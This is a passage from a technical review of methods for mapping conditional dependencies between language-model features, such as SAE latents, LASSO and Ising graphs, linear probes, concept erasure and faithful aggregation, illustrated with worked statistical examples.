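This excludes most of the dependencies that a map should show, and strongly dependent features are the hardest to recover. In the recipe example, 68% of the passages with a unit also contain an imperative. If two yes-or-no features are equally common, their correlation can't exceed the share of one feature's tokens that contain the other. The proof therefore covers such pairs only if any positive correlation between them is well below 0.06 with 256 features, or 0.008 with 16,000.

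An SAE may still recover a feature outside these limits. In the hedging experiments, an SAE with enough latents learned both features correctly when they were correlated but could each occur alone. But *Beyond SAEs* (2026) notes that tests on artificial data have found substantial failures, and that it remains unclear when recovery succeeds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even with a known dictionary, finding the right sparse code in a single pass is difficult. A standard SAE uses one linear map and a threshold for this.

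### Independence assumptions and correlated text

The usual SAE training objective also favours independence. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) interprets it as a search for the most probable code given the activations. On this reading, the squared error measures how well the code fits the activations, and the sparsity penalty corresponds to a prior over codes. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product over tokens, so each token's code is independent of the others under the prior. An L1 penalty is also a sum over latents, so the latents are independent of each other under the prior too.

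The data can outweigh this prior, so the fitted latents need not be independent. But the prior conflicts with how language models represent text. Lubana and colleagues found that directions from up to 100 preceding tokens could explain as much as 80% of the variance in an activation. Activations also became more complex later in a passage, whereas the prior assumes the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position.

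The correlation between tokens also makes chance associations more likely. Suppose two unrelated latents each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, and that this correlation decays geometrically with distance. The standard error of the correlation between the two latents is then about three times what it would be with independent tokens, so a million tokens give about as much information as 105,000 independent ones. A test that treats the tokens as independent will find too many edges.

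More text reduces this error but doesn't remove the effect of context. A graph over the latents at one token leaves out the preceding tokens, which can affect several latents at once. Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a new part, and gives the new part a sparse code. A graph over that code would remove some of the dependence due to context. How much would depend on how well the method predicts the first part.

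## What do the published maps of SAE feature dependencies show?

Researchers have drawn co-occurrence maps of SAE latents, which join latents that tend to be active on the same text. They have also drawn conditional maps, which are attempts at dependency graphs.

### Maps of co-occurrence

Jaccard similarity, a common measure of co-occurrence, is the number of tokens on which two latents are both active divided by the number on which at least one is. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* computed it and three other measures for latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. With 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers, there were more than 6 billion pairs. Some of the links it found look like logic gates. For example, a latent for mentions of Estonia is active almost only when two latents in the previous layer are both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place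 names, especially Estonian ones.

Jaccard similarity doesn't separate direct links from indirect ones. In the recipe example, 340 passages contain both a unit and an imperative and 660 contain at least one, so the similarity is 0.52, even though the two features are independent once the recipe feature is known. The measure also depends on how common the features are. Two fully independent features would still score 0.33 if each appeared in half of the passages.

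Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is zero for independent pairs, but it doesn't remove indirect links either. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, computed it for the latents of an SAE trained on a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the top 1% of pairs as edges, ran the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many internal edges, and found 814 groups of at least four latents. With about 65,000 latents, the 1% cutoff alone sets the average at about 650 edges per latent, so the map's density isn't evidence of how widespread dependencies are.

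The choice of correlation threshold can greatly change a map. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) took 258 latents from a driving model, linked two latents when their correlation exceeded a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. Its main threshold of 0.35 gave separate, interpretable clusters, but at 0.20 a single cluster contained 238 of the latents. A chain of moderately correlated pairs is enough to merge two clusters.

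### Regressing each latent on the others

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* introduced neighbourhood selection, which estimates the conditional graph of Gaussian variables one variable at a time. If we regress variable i on all the others, the coefficient of variable j is −Kᵢⱼ/Kᵢᵢ, which is zero exactly when the pair has no edge. In the recipe example, regressing units on the other two features gives a coefficient of 0.6 for recipes and 0 for imperatives. Neighbourhood selection fits these regressions with the LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero.

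*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* adapts this method to SAEs. An early trial used web text and one layer of Gemma 2 27B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. Regressing each latent on all the others would take a lot of compute, so the procedure first computes the correlation between each pair, discards those that chance could easily explain, and keeps a limited number of the strongest partners for each latent. It then runs a LASSO regression of each latent on these candidates, and draws an edge between two latents only if the regression for each one selects the other.

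The trial repeated this on 30 random samples of text and on a copy of each sample in which each latent's values were shuffled separately. Shuffling destroys every relation between latents, so any edges in the copies arise by chance.

| Samples in which the edge appears | Edges found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| at least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
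| at least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 |

Most edges that appeared only once were noise, but chance accounts for only about 3.5% of those that appeared at least twice. The 57,047 edges average less than one per latent, which is very few for a dictionary of this size.

The 302 edges that appeared in every sample joined 227 latents. Many of these latents were in tiny groups of apparent near-duplicates. A few larger groups were easy to interpret, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for "which", "who" and "that" followed by a verb. The biggest connected group had 98 latents, and its parts were less coherent.

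The trial had several acknowledged limitations. SAE latents aren't Gaussian, so the result is not a true precision graph, and the edges depend on the correlations used in screening. Stability across samples of one dataset doesn't show that the latents match the model's features. The strictest threshold seemed to leave mostly grammar, and some of the procedure's settings still needed testing.

The full study applied a revised method to two datasets, the web collection FineWeb and WMDP-bio, which covers hazardous biology. The graphs were again sparse and stable, with some structure common to both datasets and some specific to one. Neither the raw correlations nor the similarity of the latents' directions explained the graphs well, so the regressions did more than reproduce the strongest correlations. This doesn't show that the remaining edges are direct, because a graph with many created edges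 could also differ from the raw correlations.

### What the checks rule out

Repeated sampling shows how much a graph depends on the particular text drawn. It doesn't test for hidden variables, because a feature the SAE lacks is missing from every sample and has about the same effect on the graph each time.

Suppose a dictionary has latents for units and imperatives but none for recipes. The correlation between the two latents is then 0.36. Chance correlations in a sample of 200 passages are typically around 0.07, so this created edge would easily pass both checks, appearing in nearly every real sample and rarely in a shuffled one.

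The shuffled copies show what to expect if no latents are related. An edge that exceeds this baseline could come from a direct link, but it could also come from a missing feature, hedging or absorption. The 3.5% therefore estimates only the share of edges due to chance, and the share of created edges could be far higher.

Screening candidates before the regression can also remove real edges. In the lost-edge example, A and B are independent, but their partial correlation given H is −0.25. A correlation screen would drop B from A's list of candidates, so the regression could not find the edge. The full study screens by "support", which usually means the set of tokens on which a latent is active. This might keep some pairs that a correlation screen would drop, but any screen that examines two latents at a time will tend to discard independent pairs. In the odd-and-even exercises, such a screen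 would discard all three pairs, although any two of the features determine the third.

Screening can also create edges by removing the variables that would explain a correlation. Suppose several latents each equal the sum of the same ten independent features, plus independent noise with the same variance as the sum. Any two of these latents have a correlation of 0.5, but each latent has a correlation of only 0.22 with each feature. If there are enough such latents, they will fill one another's candidate lists, and the features they share will be left out.

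### Sparse latents in a linear regression

Even without screening or hidden variables, a linear regression can fail badly on sparse latents. Suppose latents a and b are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of each other. Two other latents, X and Y, can be active only when both a and b are. On those tokens, X and Y are each active 90% of the time, again independently. X and Y are therefore independent given a and b.

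X and Y have a correlation of 0.900. Regressing out a and b lowers it only to 0.898, so the LASSO would draw a strong edge between two conditionally independent latents. This happens because when either a or b is active, the other usually isn't. X is inactive in those cases, so any weighted sum of a and b explains less than 2% of X's variance. The Estonia latent suggests that SAEs do contain combinations of this kind, at least between layers.

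Yin and colleagues also use the LASSO, but they regress the latents of a later layer on those of an earlier one, which gives each edge a direction. They describe the linear model as a "surrogate" for the network's computation and don't assume that it includes every common cause. They tested their method on a benchmark of 16 synthetic circuits and one real task, with model components as the nodes instead of latents. It was about as accurate as methods based on intervention and needed much less compute.

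They also argue that the penalty makes the map "conservative", because it removes weak dependencies, including those due to omitted variables. But the effect of an omitted variable needn't be weak. In the created-edge example, suppose A is in the earlier layer, B in the later one, and the SAE misses their common cause H. Regressing B on A then gives a coefficient of 1/3, and a penalty that removed this link would also remove many real ones.

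### Maps of on/off states

Bhalla and colleagues, whose plots of days and colours came up in the discussion of PCA, argue that Gaussian methods are unsuitable for SAE latents, which are mostly zero and never negative. They record only whether each latent is active (s = 1) or not (s = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ adjusts how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j given all the others. If the others stay fixed, switching latent j on adds 4Jᵢⱼ to the log-odds that latent i is on.

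In the recipe example, the chance of a unit rises from 20% to 80% when the passage is a recipe. The recipe–unit coupling is therefore about 0.69, and the unit–imperative coupling is zero. If we leave out the recipe feature, the unit–imperative coupling becomes 0.38. An Ising map is thus as vulnerable to hidden variables as a map of partial correlations. But it handles the X and Y example above better, because an Ising model can represent that example as accurately as we like with no coupling between X and Y.

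Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of each latent's probability given the states of all the others. An exact fit would require summing over every on/off pattern, and 512 latents have 2⁵¹² of them. Each probability in the product has the form of a logistic regression, so the method resembles neighbourhood selection with binary variables. They penalise the couplings, choosing the strength of the penalty with a criterion that favours sparse graphs, and then search for groups of latents with large positive or negative couplings.

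They first tested this on artificial data with known structure. They placed 48 manifolds (shapes such as circles, spheres and line segments) in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, chosen at random, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and fitted Ising models to the codes. With about 8 to 16 active latents per data point, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true manifolds. The blocks were weak with fewer active latents and broke into pieces with more.

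This shows that couplings can reveal which latents represent the same object. It doesn't test whether couplings separate direct links from indirect ones, because the manifolds were chosen at random, with no chains or common causes among them. A map of plain co-occurrence might also have revealed which latents represent the same object.

The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B leaves the same question open. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and computed the similarity of every pair by five measures. A good measure should give high values within a concept and low values between concepts. The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the chance that one latent is active when another is) separated the concepts most clearly. Pointwise mutual information separated them less clearly, and the correlation of activation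 strengths and the similarity of the latents' directions failed to separate them.

Despite its name, conditional co-activation doesn't account for any third latent. It did about as well as the Ising couplings, so this test gives no evidence that conditioning on the other latents helps. The test also covered only nine latents, which the researchers had selected using labelled data.

### How an SAE divides a curved concept

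An SAE can represent a curved concept, such as the circle of the days of the week, in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call "capture", a small group of latents spans the plane of the circle, and they are active together for every day. In "shattering", each day has its own latent, so no two are active together. In "dilution", which falls between these, several overlapping latents are active for each day, and the set changes gradually around the circle.

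The sign of the couplings between latents depends on how the SAE represents a concept. Latents that capture a concept together have positive couplings, latents that shatter it have negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture of both. An edge between two "day" latents may therefore reflect how the SAE divided up the concept rather than a relation between two features of the text.

Negative links of this kind are hard to find with correlations. Suppose each of seven weekday latents is active on 0.1% of tokens and no two are ever active together. The correlation between any two is then only −0.001, so a correlation screen would almost certainly discard the pair. Their coupling can still be strongly negative, but estimating it requires a lot of text. Two independent latents this rare would be active together only about once in a million tokens, so seeing no joint activation in a million tokens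 is weak evidence that they exclude each other.

Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama mostly show dilution. On the "years" manifold, for example, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. The researchers warn that such mixed latents blur the pattern of co-activation, so recovering the manifolds is "possible but unreliable". They consider their method a workaround until someone designs an SAE that treats a whole manifold as a unit.

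### When exactly k latents are active

Bhalla and colleagues cite a theorem that a zero coupling between two latents means they are conditionally independent given all the others. The theorem requires every on/off pattern to have a positive probability and the true distribution to have the pairwise form of the Ising model. The distributions in the odd-and-even exercises don't have this form, and their fitted couplings would all be zero despite the dependence.

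The first requirement fails for TopK SAEs, which normally have exactly k active latents on every token. Suppose we know the states of all but two latents, and k − 1 of the known ones are active. Exactly one of the remaining two must then be active, so the state of either determines the state of the other. Two latents are therefore dependent given the rest whenever either one can be active alongside the same k − 1 others. A strict dependency graph would join all such pairs, regardless of which features they represent.

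The couplings aren't unique in this case either. With a fixed number of active latents, the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs is the same for every possible pattern. Adding the same constant to every coupling therefore leaves the pattern probabilities unchanged, so a coupling of zero has no special meaning. The penalty and the fitting method affect which couplings end up as zero.

The TopK constraint may have little effect on a map. If k of 512 latents were chosen at random, any two would have a correlation of only about −0.002. The constraint has a strong effect only when we condition on all the other latents at once, and a penalised regression uses only a few of them. This is probably why the synthetic test, which used TopK SAEs, still produced clear blocks. The manifolds in that test were constrained in the same way, since exactly four were present in every data point.

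The argument doesn't apply to most other types of SAE. BatchTopK SAEs, including the Matryoshka SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained, fix the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so the number on any one token can vary. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed number. The LASSO maps use JumpReLU SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), so the argument doesn't apply to those maps.

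However, the requirement that every pattern be possible fails for these SAEs too, if they have more latents than the activation has dimensions. In the earlier example of three latents with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the readouts always add up to zero, so the three can't all be positive at once. For 32,768 latents that each apply a fixed threshold to a linear readout of a 4,096-dimensional activation, at most about 2¹⁷⁸¹² of the 2³²⁷⁶⁸ patterns are possible. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a zero coupling implies conditional independence in these SAEs, though unlike the fixed count in a TopK SAE, the impossible patterns don't make every interchangeable pair dependent.

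### What the maps recover

The best evidence that these maps contain real information comes from groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues applied their Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE without using any labels. It put the latents for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already identified by other means, into separate groups. It also found a new group that seems to represent uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing.

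Groups of latents may also be easier to reproduce than individual ones. Bhalla and colleagues compared latents across different SAEs and found that they matched poorly on random text but strongly when compared only on activations from one manifold. Two SAEs can therefore divide a concept differently and still preserve its overall shape.

Several co-occurrence maps have passed tests against outside information. Winnicki and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to connect latents that were active in the same sentences of a biology textbook, and material from the same chapter ended up close together on the map. Their procedure for choosing latents favoured those concentrated in particular chapters, which weakens this evidence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* ran a more demanding test, using the groups in its map to predict how a model's answers would change after training on pairs of preferred and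 rejected answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variance in these changes across groups. Deng, Hu and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*) found groups of co-active latents from a handful of prompts, and switching these groups off changed the model's answers in predictable ways.

None of these three maps conditions on other latents, so a map can be useful without being a dependency graph. The evidence for individual edges is much weaker. In the LASSO trial, many edges recurred far more often than expected by chance, but unlike the *E. coli* study, the trial had no known graph to compare them with. Researchers could create artificial data in which some features cause others and some have common causes, train an SAE, fit a graph to its latents, and check which edges remain.

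## Can linear probes show which features depend on each other?

In a graph built from linear probes, every node has a label from the start. Researchers can also measure how accurately each probe predicts its label, which is much harder for an SAE latent. Partial correlations between the probes' outputs can show conditional dependence if the outputs are accurate and the set of probes includes the right features. Some researchers compare the angles between the probes' weight vectors to see how the concepts relate, but these angles don't show conditional dependence.

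### What a probe computes

Let x be an activation with covariance matrix Σ and let y be the label, both with mean zero. A least-squares probe uses the weights w that minimise the average squared difference between wᵀx and y. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = Cov(x, y), so

w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

Cov(x, y) lists the covariance of each entry of the activation with the label. For a yes-or-no label, it points along the difference between the mean activation with the property and the mean without it. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adjusts for everything else that varies in the training activations, so the probe's direction depends on the other features in the training data. (Many probes use logistic regression, which has no such formula, but other features influence its weights too.)

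For example, suppose a model represents two features, each with variance 1, along perpendicular directions, with independent noise of variance 1 in each direction. If the features are independent in the training data, the probe for the first feature gives no weight to the second direction. If their correlation is 0.8, the second direction helps compensate for noise in the first, so the probe gives it 59% as much weight as the first. The angle between the two features' probes falls from 90 to 29 degrees, although the model represents the features as before.

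A probe's direction also depends on how it is fitted. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, point out that a least-squares probe's weight along each principal component is the component's covariance with the label divided by its variance. A tiny covariance, even one due to chance, can therefore give a component with very little variance a large weight. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, adds a constant to each variance, which limits this effect. For birth years in Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe fitted the labels best, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to one chosen for its effect on the model's answers, while a ridge probe with a suitable penalty came much closer to that direction.

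### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second channel contains none of the signal. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no signal twice the weight of the channel that has it.

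A linear probe's weights w are a filter that extracts a feature from the activations x. Haufe and colleagues prove that the matching pattern, which describes how the activations vary with the probe's output, is Σw divided by the variance of that output, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a least-squares probe trained to predict y, Σw equals Cov(x, y).

A probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes and found a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The patterns also changed less than the weights when the training data changed. Among five versions of each probe, trained on different subsets of the questions, the least similar pair of patterns had a median cosine of 0.99, compared with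 0.82–0.84 for the weights. This difference in stability can be larger when the training topics change. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports that, in one model's English data, the agreement between two halves of the topics was 0.52 for probe weights and 0.86 for differences of means.

### Angles between probes

The covariance of two linear probes' readouts is wᵢᵀΣwⱼ, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine between the weights leaves out Σ, so it is guaranteed to equal the readouts' correlation only if the activations have the same variance in every direction. Even a correct correlation would not distinguish direct dependencies from indirect ones.

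In the earlier chain, labelled A–B–C here, each feature has a variance of 1 and neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. A and C have a correlation of 0.64 but no edge between them. We assume that the model represents the three features without noise along perpendicular directions. The ridge probes below add 1 to the variance of each component.

| | A–B | A–C |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | 0.62 | 0 |
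| Cosine of least-squares probes | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of ridge probes | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Cosine of patterns | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The least-squares probes show no relation between A and B, which share an edge, while the patterns make A and C look almost identical. As the ridge penalty grows, the weights turn from the filter towards the pattern, so a researcher could get almost any answer in between by changing the penalty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) argues that the pattern is the better choice for specifying a concept. That may be right, but the angle between two patterns still doesn't show whether their features share an edge. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't separate correlated signals either.

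In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral concepts, such as care and fairness. The probes' weights had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as a sign that the model relates the moral concepts to one another. But each probe had its own 64 training sentences, half of them moral examples tagged with a single concept, so the data contain no information about how the concepts occur together. The similarity could come from anything that moral sentences share, such as emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson notes the controls don't rule out.

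In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that image models have similar directions for concepts that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", both common in pictures of men. They treat a cosine near zero as a sign of independence, and adjusted the directions until they were almost perpendicular, with little loss of accuracy. This may help someone change one concept without changing the other, but it doesn't make the readouts independent. For example, the sum and difference of two uncorrelated variables with variances 4 and 1 are perpendicular readouts, but they have a correlation of 0.6. Conversely, if sex explains why beards and neckties occur together, the two are conditionally independent given sex, however similar their directions are.

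### Probes as noisy measurements

A researcher who wants to find conditional dependencies between features should run all the probes on the same text and compute partial correlations from their outputs. The result depends on how accurate the probes are.

In the chain, suppose the readouts for A and C are exact, but the readout for B contains independent noise of variance 0.25, so that 80% of its variance is signal. Its correlation with A and with C falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × √0.8, or about 0.716. The partial correlation of A and C given this readout is

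(0.64 − 0.716²) / (1 − 0.716²) = 0.128 / 0.488 = 0.26

The true value is zero. The noise also weakens the real edge between A and B, from 0.62 to 0.48.

*Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula. If ρ is the correlation between neighbours and γ² is the noise variance divided by the signal variance, the partial correlation is γ²ρ²/(1 + γ² − ρ²). As the noise grows, this approaches ρ², its value when B is missing from the graph, so measuring B poorly has part of the same effect as leaving it out. In this chain, the readout would have to be about 97% signal to bring the false edge's partial correlation below 0.05.

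Measurement error is a familiar problem in causal discovery, which infers causes and effects from data. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) notes that measured quantities usually don't cause one another even when the underlying variables do, and proposes a practical correction. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the error variances are known, one can calculate the covariance matrix of the true variables and use standard methods. If the variances are unknown, one has to make further assumptions. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022), for instance, assumes linear relations and non-Gaussian variables.

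Zhang and colleagues assume that each error is independent of the true variables, but probes can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the activation contains A and C exactly, and B with the noise described above. A least-squares probe for B, trained on text with these correlations, will also use A and C because they help to predict B. The probe then explains 88% of the variance in B, up from 80%, but the partial correlation of A and C given its output is −0.31, a stronger false edge than before and with the opposite sign. This happens because the output contains some of A and C, so it behaves like their common effect. If the three features were independent in the training text, the probe would give A and C no weight, and the false edge would be 0.26 again.

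### Training on correlated concepts

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this kind of mixing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no concepts, T and N. A score of T + 0.5N ranks every text with T above every text without it, just as T does, but the score also changes whenever N changes.

Klein tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One group learned to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, from reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested these probes on edited reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, the edits moved the service score by 54–83% of the average gap between positive and negative reviews. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the person's gender moved the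 score by 9–42% of the gap.

The training data caused most of this. First-person wording has almost no relation to sentiment in ordinary product reviews, but sentiment probes still responded to it when Klein selected training reviews in which the two were correlated. When the concepts were uncorrelated in training, the average shift was at most 8% in three of the four settings. It remained as high as 28% for some of the Qwen service probes, perhaps because the model represents opinions of food and service along similar directions. Removing the unwanted concept from the activations before training also helped, reducing the effect of gender on the surgeon and nurse probes in Qwen from 22% to 7% with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

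Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, report more encouraging results. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between pairs of concepts. Probe outputs matched the true labels about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and probes outperformed SAEs at correlations up to 0.9. They conclude that researchers who know in advance which concepts they want should use supervised methods. These results are compatible with Klein's. Two balanced labels that agree 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8, and Mueller and colleagues' probes had also begun to degrade at that level. Mueller and colleagues' measure also compares each output with its own label, so it could miss some of the mixing that Klein's edits detect.

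Readouts can severely mix closely related concepts. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that readouts for facts about people roughly preserved the correlations between those facts. But the readout trained on the year a person started work predicted birth year better than the birth-year readout did. In a dependency graph, an edge between two such readouts may mostly reflect their overlap.

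### Which concepts to probe

Every feature without a probe is a hidden variable, so even perfect probes for units and imperatives leave a created edge between them if no probe detects recipes. Adding a probe can also add an edge. Suppose violence and profanity each appear in 10% of passages, independently, and a third probe labels a passage unsuitable for children if it contains either one. Given this label, the partial correlation of violence and profanity is −0.90, because an unsuitable passage without violence must contain profanity. The edge is correct for the three-node graph, but it comes from the definition of the label. Researchers often probe for broad categories, such as toxicity, that combine several narrower ones, so they should expect negative edges of this kind.

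### Removing a concept from the activations

Researchers can also remove a concept from the activations, instead of giving it its own node, and draw the graph over the remaining features. The simplest method is orthogonal projection, which subtracts the activation's component along one direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. They prove that a change prevents this detection if and only if every entry of the new activation has zero covariance with the concept.

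For a single concept y, let c = Cov(x, y) and let ŷ = wᵀx be the output of the least-squares probe. Their formula then simplifies to

x′ = x − c ŷ / Var(ŷ)

The covariance of x with ŷ is Σw, which equals c. Dividing c by the variance of ŷ therefore gives the coefficients for regressing each entry of the activation on ŷ, so LEACE regresses out the best linear predictor of the concept. It measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern, whereas orthogonal projection uses the same direction for both steps.

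Suppose we remove B from the noise-free chain.

| Method | Correlation of A and C afterwards | Variance in B still linearly predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection, probe direction | 0.64 | 78% |
| Orthogonal projection, pattern direction | −0.68 | 0% |
| LEACE | 0 | 0% |

Projecting out the probe direction deletes B's coordinate and leaves A and C unchanged, which has the same effect on the graph as dropping B. Projecting out the pattern direction erases B, but it also subtracts a weighted sum of all three features from both A and C, which creates a strong negative edge between them. LEACE subtracts 0.8 times B from each and gives the correct result. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projection and LEACE are equivalent when the activations' entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1.

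Projecting out one probe direction after another is a poor substitute. Belrose and colleagues tested such a method on parts of speech in BERT, an earlier language model. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Each dimension removed unnecessarily may contain other features that belong in the graph.

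LEACE gives the correct graph in the chain because the activation contains B exactly. With the noisy version of B, it regresses out a prediction of B that includes some of A and C, which leaves them with a correlation of −0.31, as before. Belrose and colleagues also describe a version that regresses out the label itself, which avoids the problem but requires a label for every text. Erasure over a whole dataset can also leave a dependence within parts of it, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) considers erasing a concept separately within each category of another variable.

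### Using the labels to correct the graph

Researchers can correct some of these errors with labelled text. In both noisy versions of the chain, the readout for B has the right covariances with A and C, and only its variance is wrong. The variance is 1.25 with independent noise and 0.88 for the probe that also uses A and C, while the variance of B in the labelled text is 1. Using 1 in place of either number brings the partial correlation of A and C back to zero.

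The errors of imperfect readouts may be correlated, so researchers also need to estimate the errors' covariances. They can do this if the same texts have labels for all the concepts. The corrections may fail on new text where the concepts correlate differently.

With a complete set of labels, researchers can also draw a graph from the labels and compare it with the graph from the readouts. An edge that appears only in the readout graph may arise because the probes make errors or because the model represents some texts' features incorrectly. In the second case, correcting the readouts to match the labels would hide a real property of the model.

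## Which conditions make a reduced map faithful, and can they be tested?

Researchers can check a map of a few chosen concepts if they have a complete set of labels, but most features have no labels. For those features, researchers need to know under which conditions a reduction leaves the edges unchanged, and whether they can tell from the data that those conditions hold.

### Sufficiency and faithfulness

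*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) defines two such conditions for variables that come in groups, such as sea temperatures at many points in one region. A researcher replaces each group with a summary computed from that group alone.

The reduction has aggregation sufficiency if, whenever two groups are independent given some other groups, their summaries are independent given the summaries of those other groups. This ensures that the reduction creates no new edges. It has aggregation faithfulness if the converse holds, which ensures that no edges are lost. Dropping a variable is a special case in which the summary is a constant.

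Averaging a and b violates sufficiency when Y and Z depend on a + 2b. A linear combination can also violate faithfulness. Suppose a feature x influences both variables in a group, so that the first equals x plus noise and the second equals 2x plus noise. Twice the first variable minus the second contains no x, so a researcher who keeps only this combination loses the edge between x and the group.

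Both conditions cover every conditioning set, because methods for finding causal graphs test many of them. With 20 groups, there are 190 pairs and about 50 million combinations of a pair and a conditioning set. A dependency graph uses only one conditioning set per pair, so a faithful map needs to preserve the statements for only 190 of these combinations. However, those statements are hard to test because they have the largest conditioning sets.

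### Scoring a reduction

Checking both conditions directly would require the graph over the full groups, which the researcher is trying to avoid estimating. Ninad and colleagues propose two scores that need fewer tests. For the independence score, a search algorithm finds independencies among the summaries, and the researcher repeats each test on the full groups. The score is the proportion of these independencies that still hold, and a low score suggests lost edges. The dependence score is the proportion of dependencies among the summaries that still hold on the full groups, and a low score suggests created edges.

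A complete dependence score would take too many tests, so they suggest testing only the most statistically significant dependence for each pair that the algorithm joins. This shortcut can miss created edges. In the a + 2b example, Y and Z have a correlation of 0.83 without conditioning and 0.33 given a + b. The shortcut would test only the 0.83 correlation, which is a real dependence in the full data, so it would not detect that the edge is false. Someone drawing a dependency graph should instead test each joined pair given all the other groups.

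In simulations with linear effects and Gaussian noise, Ninad and colleagues compared tests on each group's average or first principal component with tests on the full groups. Averages did worse as positive and negative effects became more evenly mixed, because opposite effects cancel. First principal components did worse when they had less weight in the data. As the number of links between groups increased, a smaller share of the edges found with first principal components was correct.

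They also tested a method that adds principal components to each summary until the independence score reaches a target, which they set at 0.8. The data came from a climate simulator with three regions, 49 grid points per region and 200 time steps. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Variables used | Share of found edges that are correct | Share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|
| All 49 grid points per region | 0.66 | 0.98 |
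| Principal components, number set by the score | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The reduction improved the graph here, probably because tests on 49-dimensional groups are unreliable with so few time steps. In another simulation with a target score of only 0.7, the full groups did better than the reduction once there were enough samples. When the target was raised to 0.9, the reduction found more of the true edges.

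The scores depend on the accuracy of the tests on the full groups. If these tests miss real dependencies, the independence score will be too high and the dependence score too low. Neither score can reveal a variable that is missing from every group.

### Keeping the regression direction

A simpler condition applies to one pair of features at a time. Suppose features Y and Z are independent given the other variables, S, and let s be a summary of S. If s keeps everything in S that helps predict Y, then Y and Z are also independent given s.

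The best prediction of Y from Z and S depends only on s, because Z adds nothing once S is known and S adds nothing once s is known. Knowing Z therefore doesn't improve a prediction made from s alone. The same argument applies to the whole distribution of Y as well as its average. It requires S to add nothing beyond s when predicting one member of the pair, not both.

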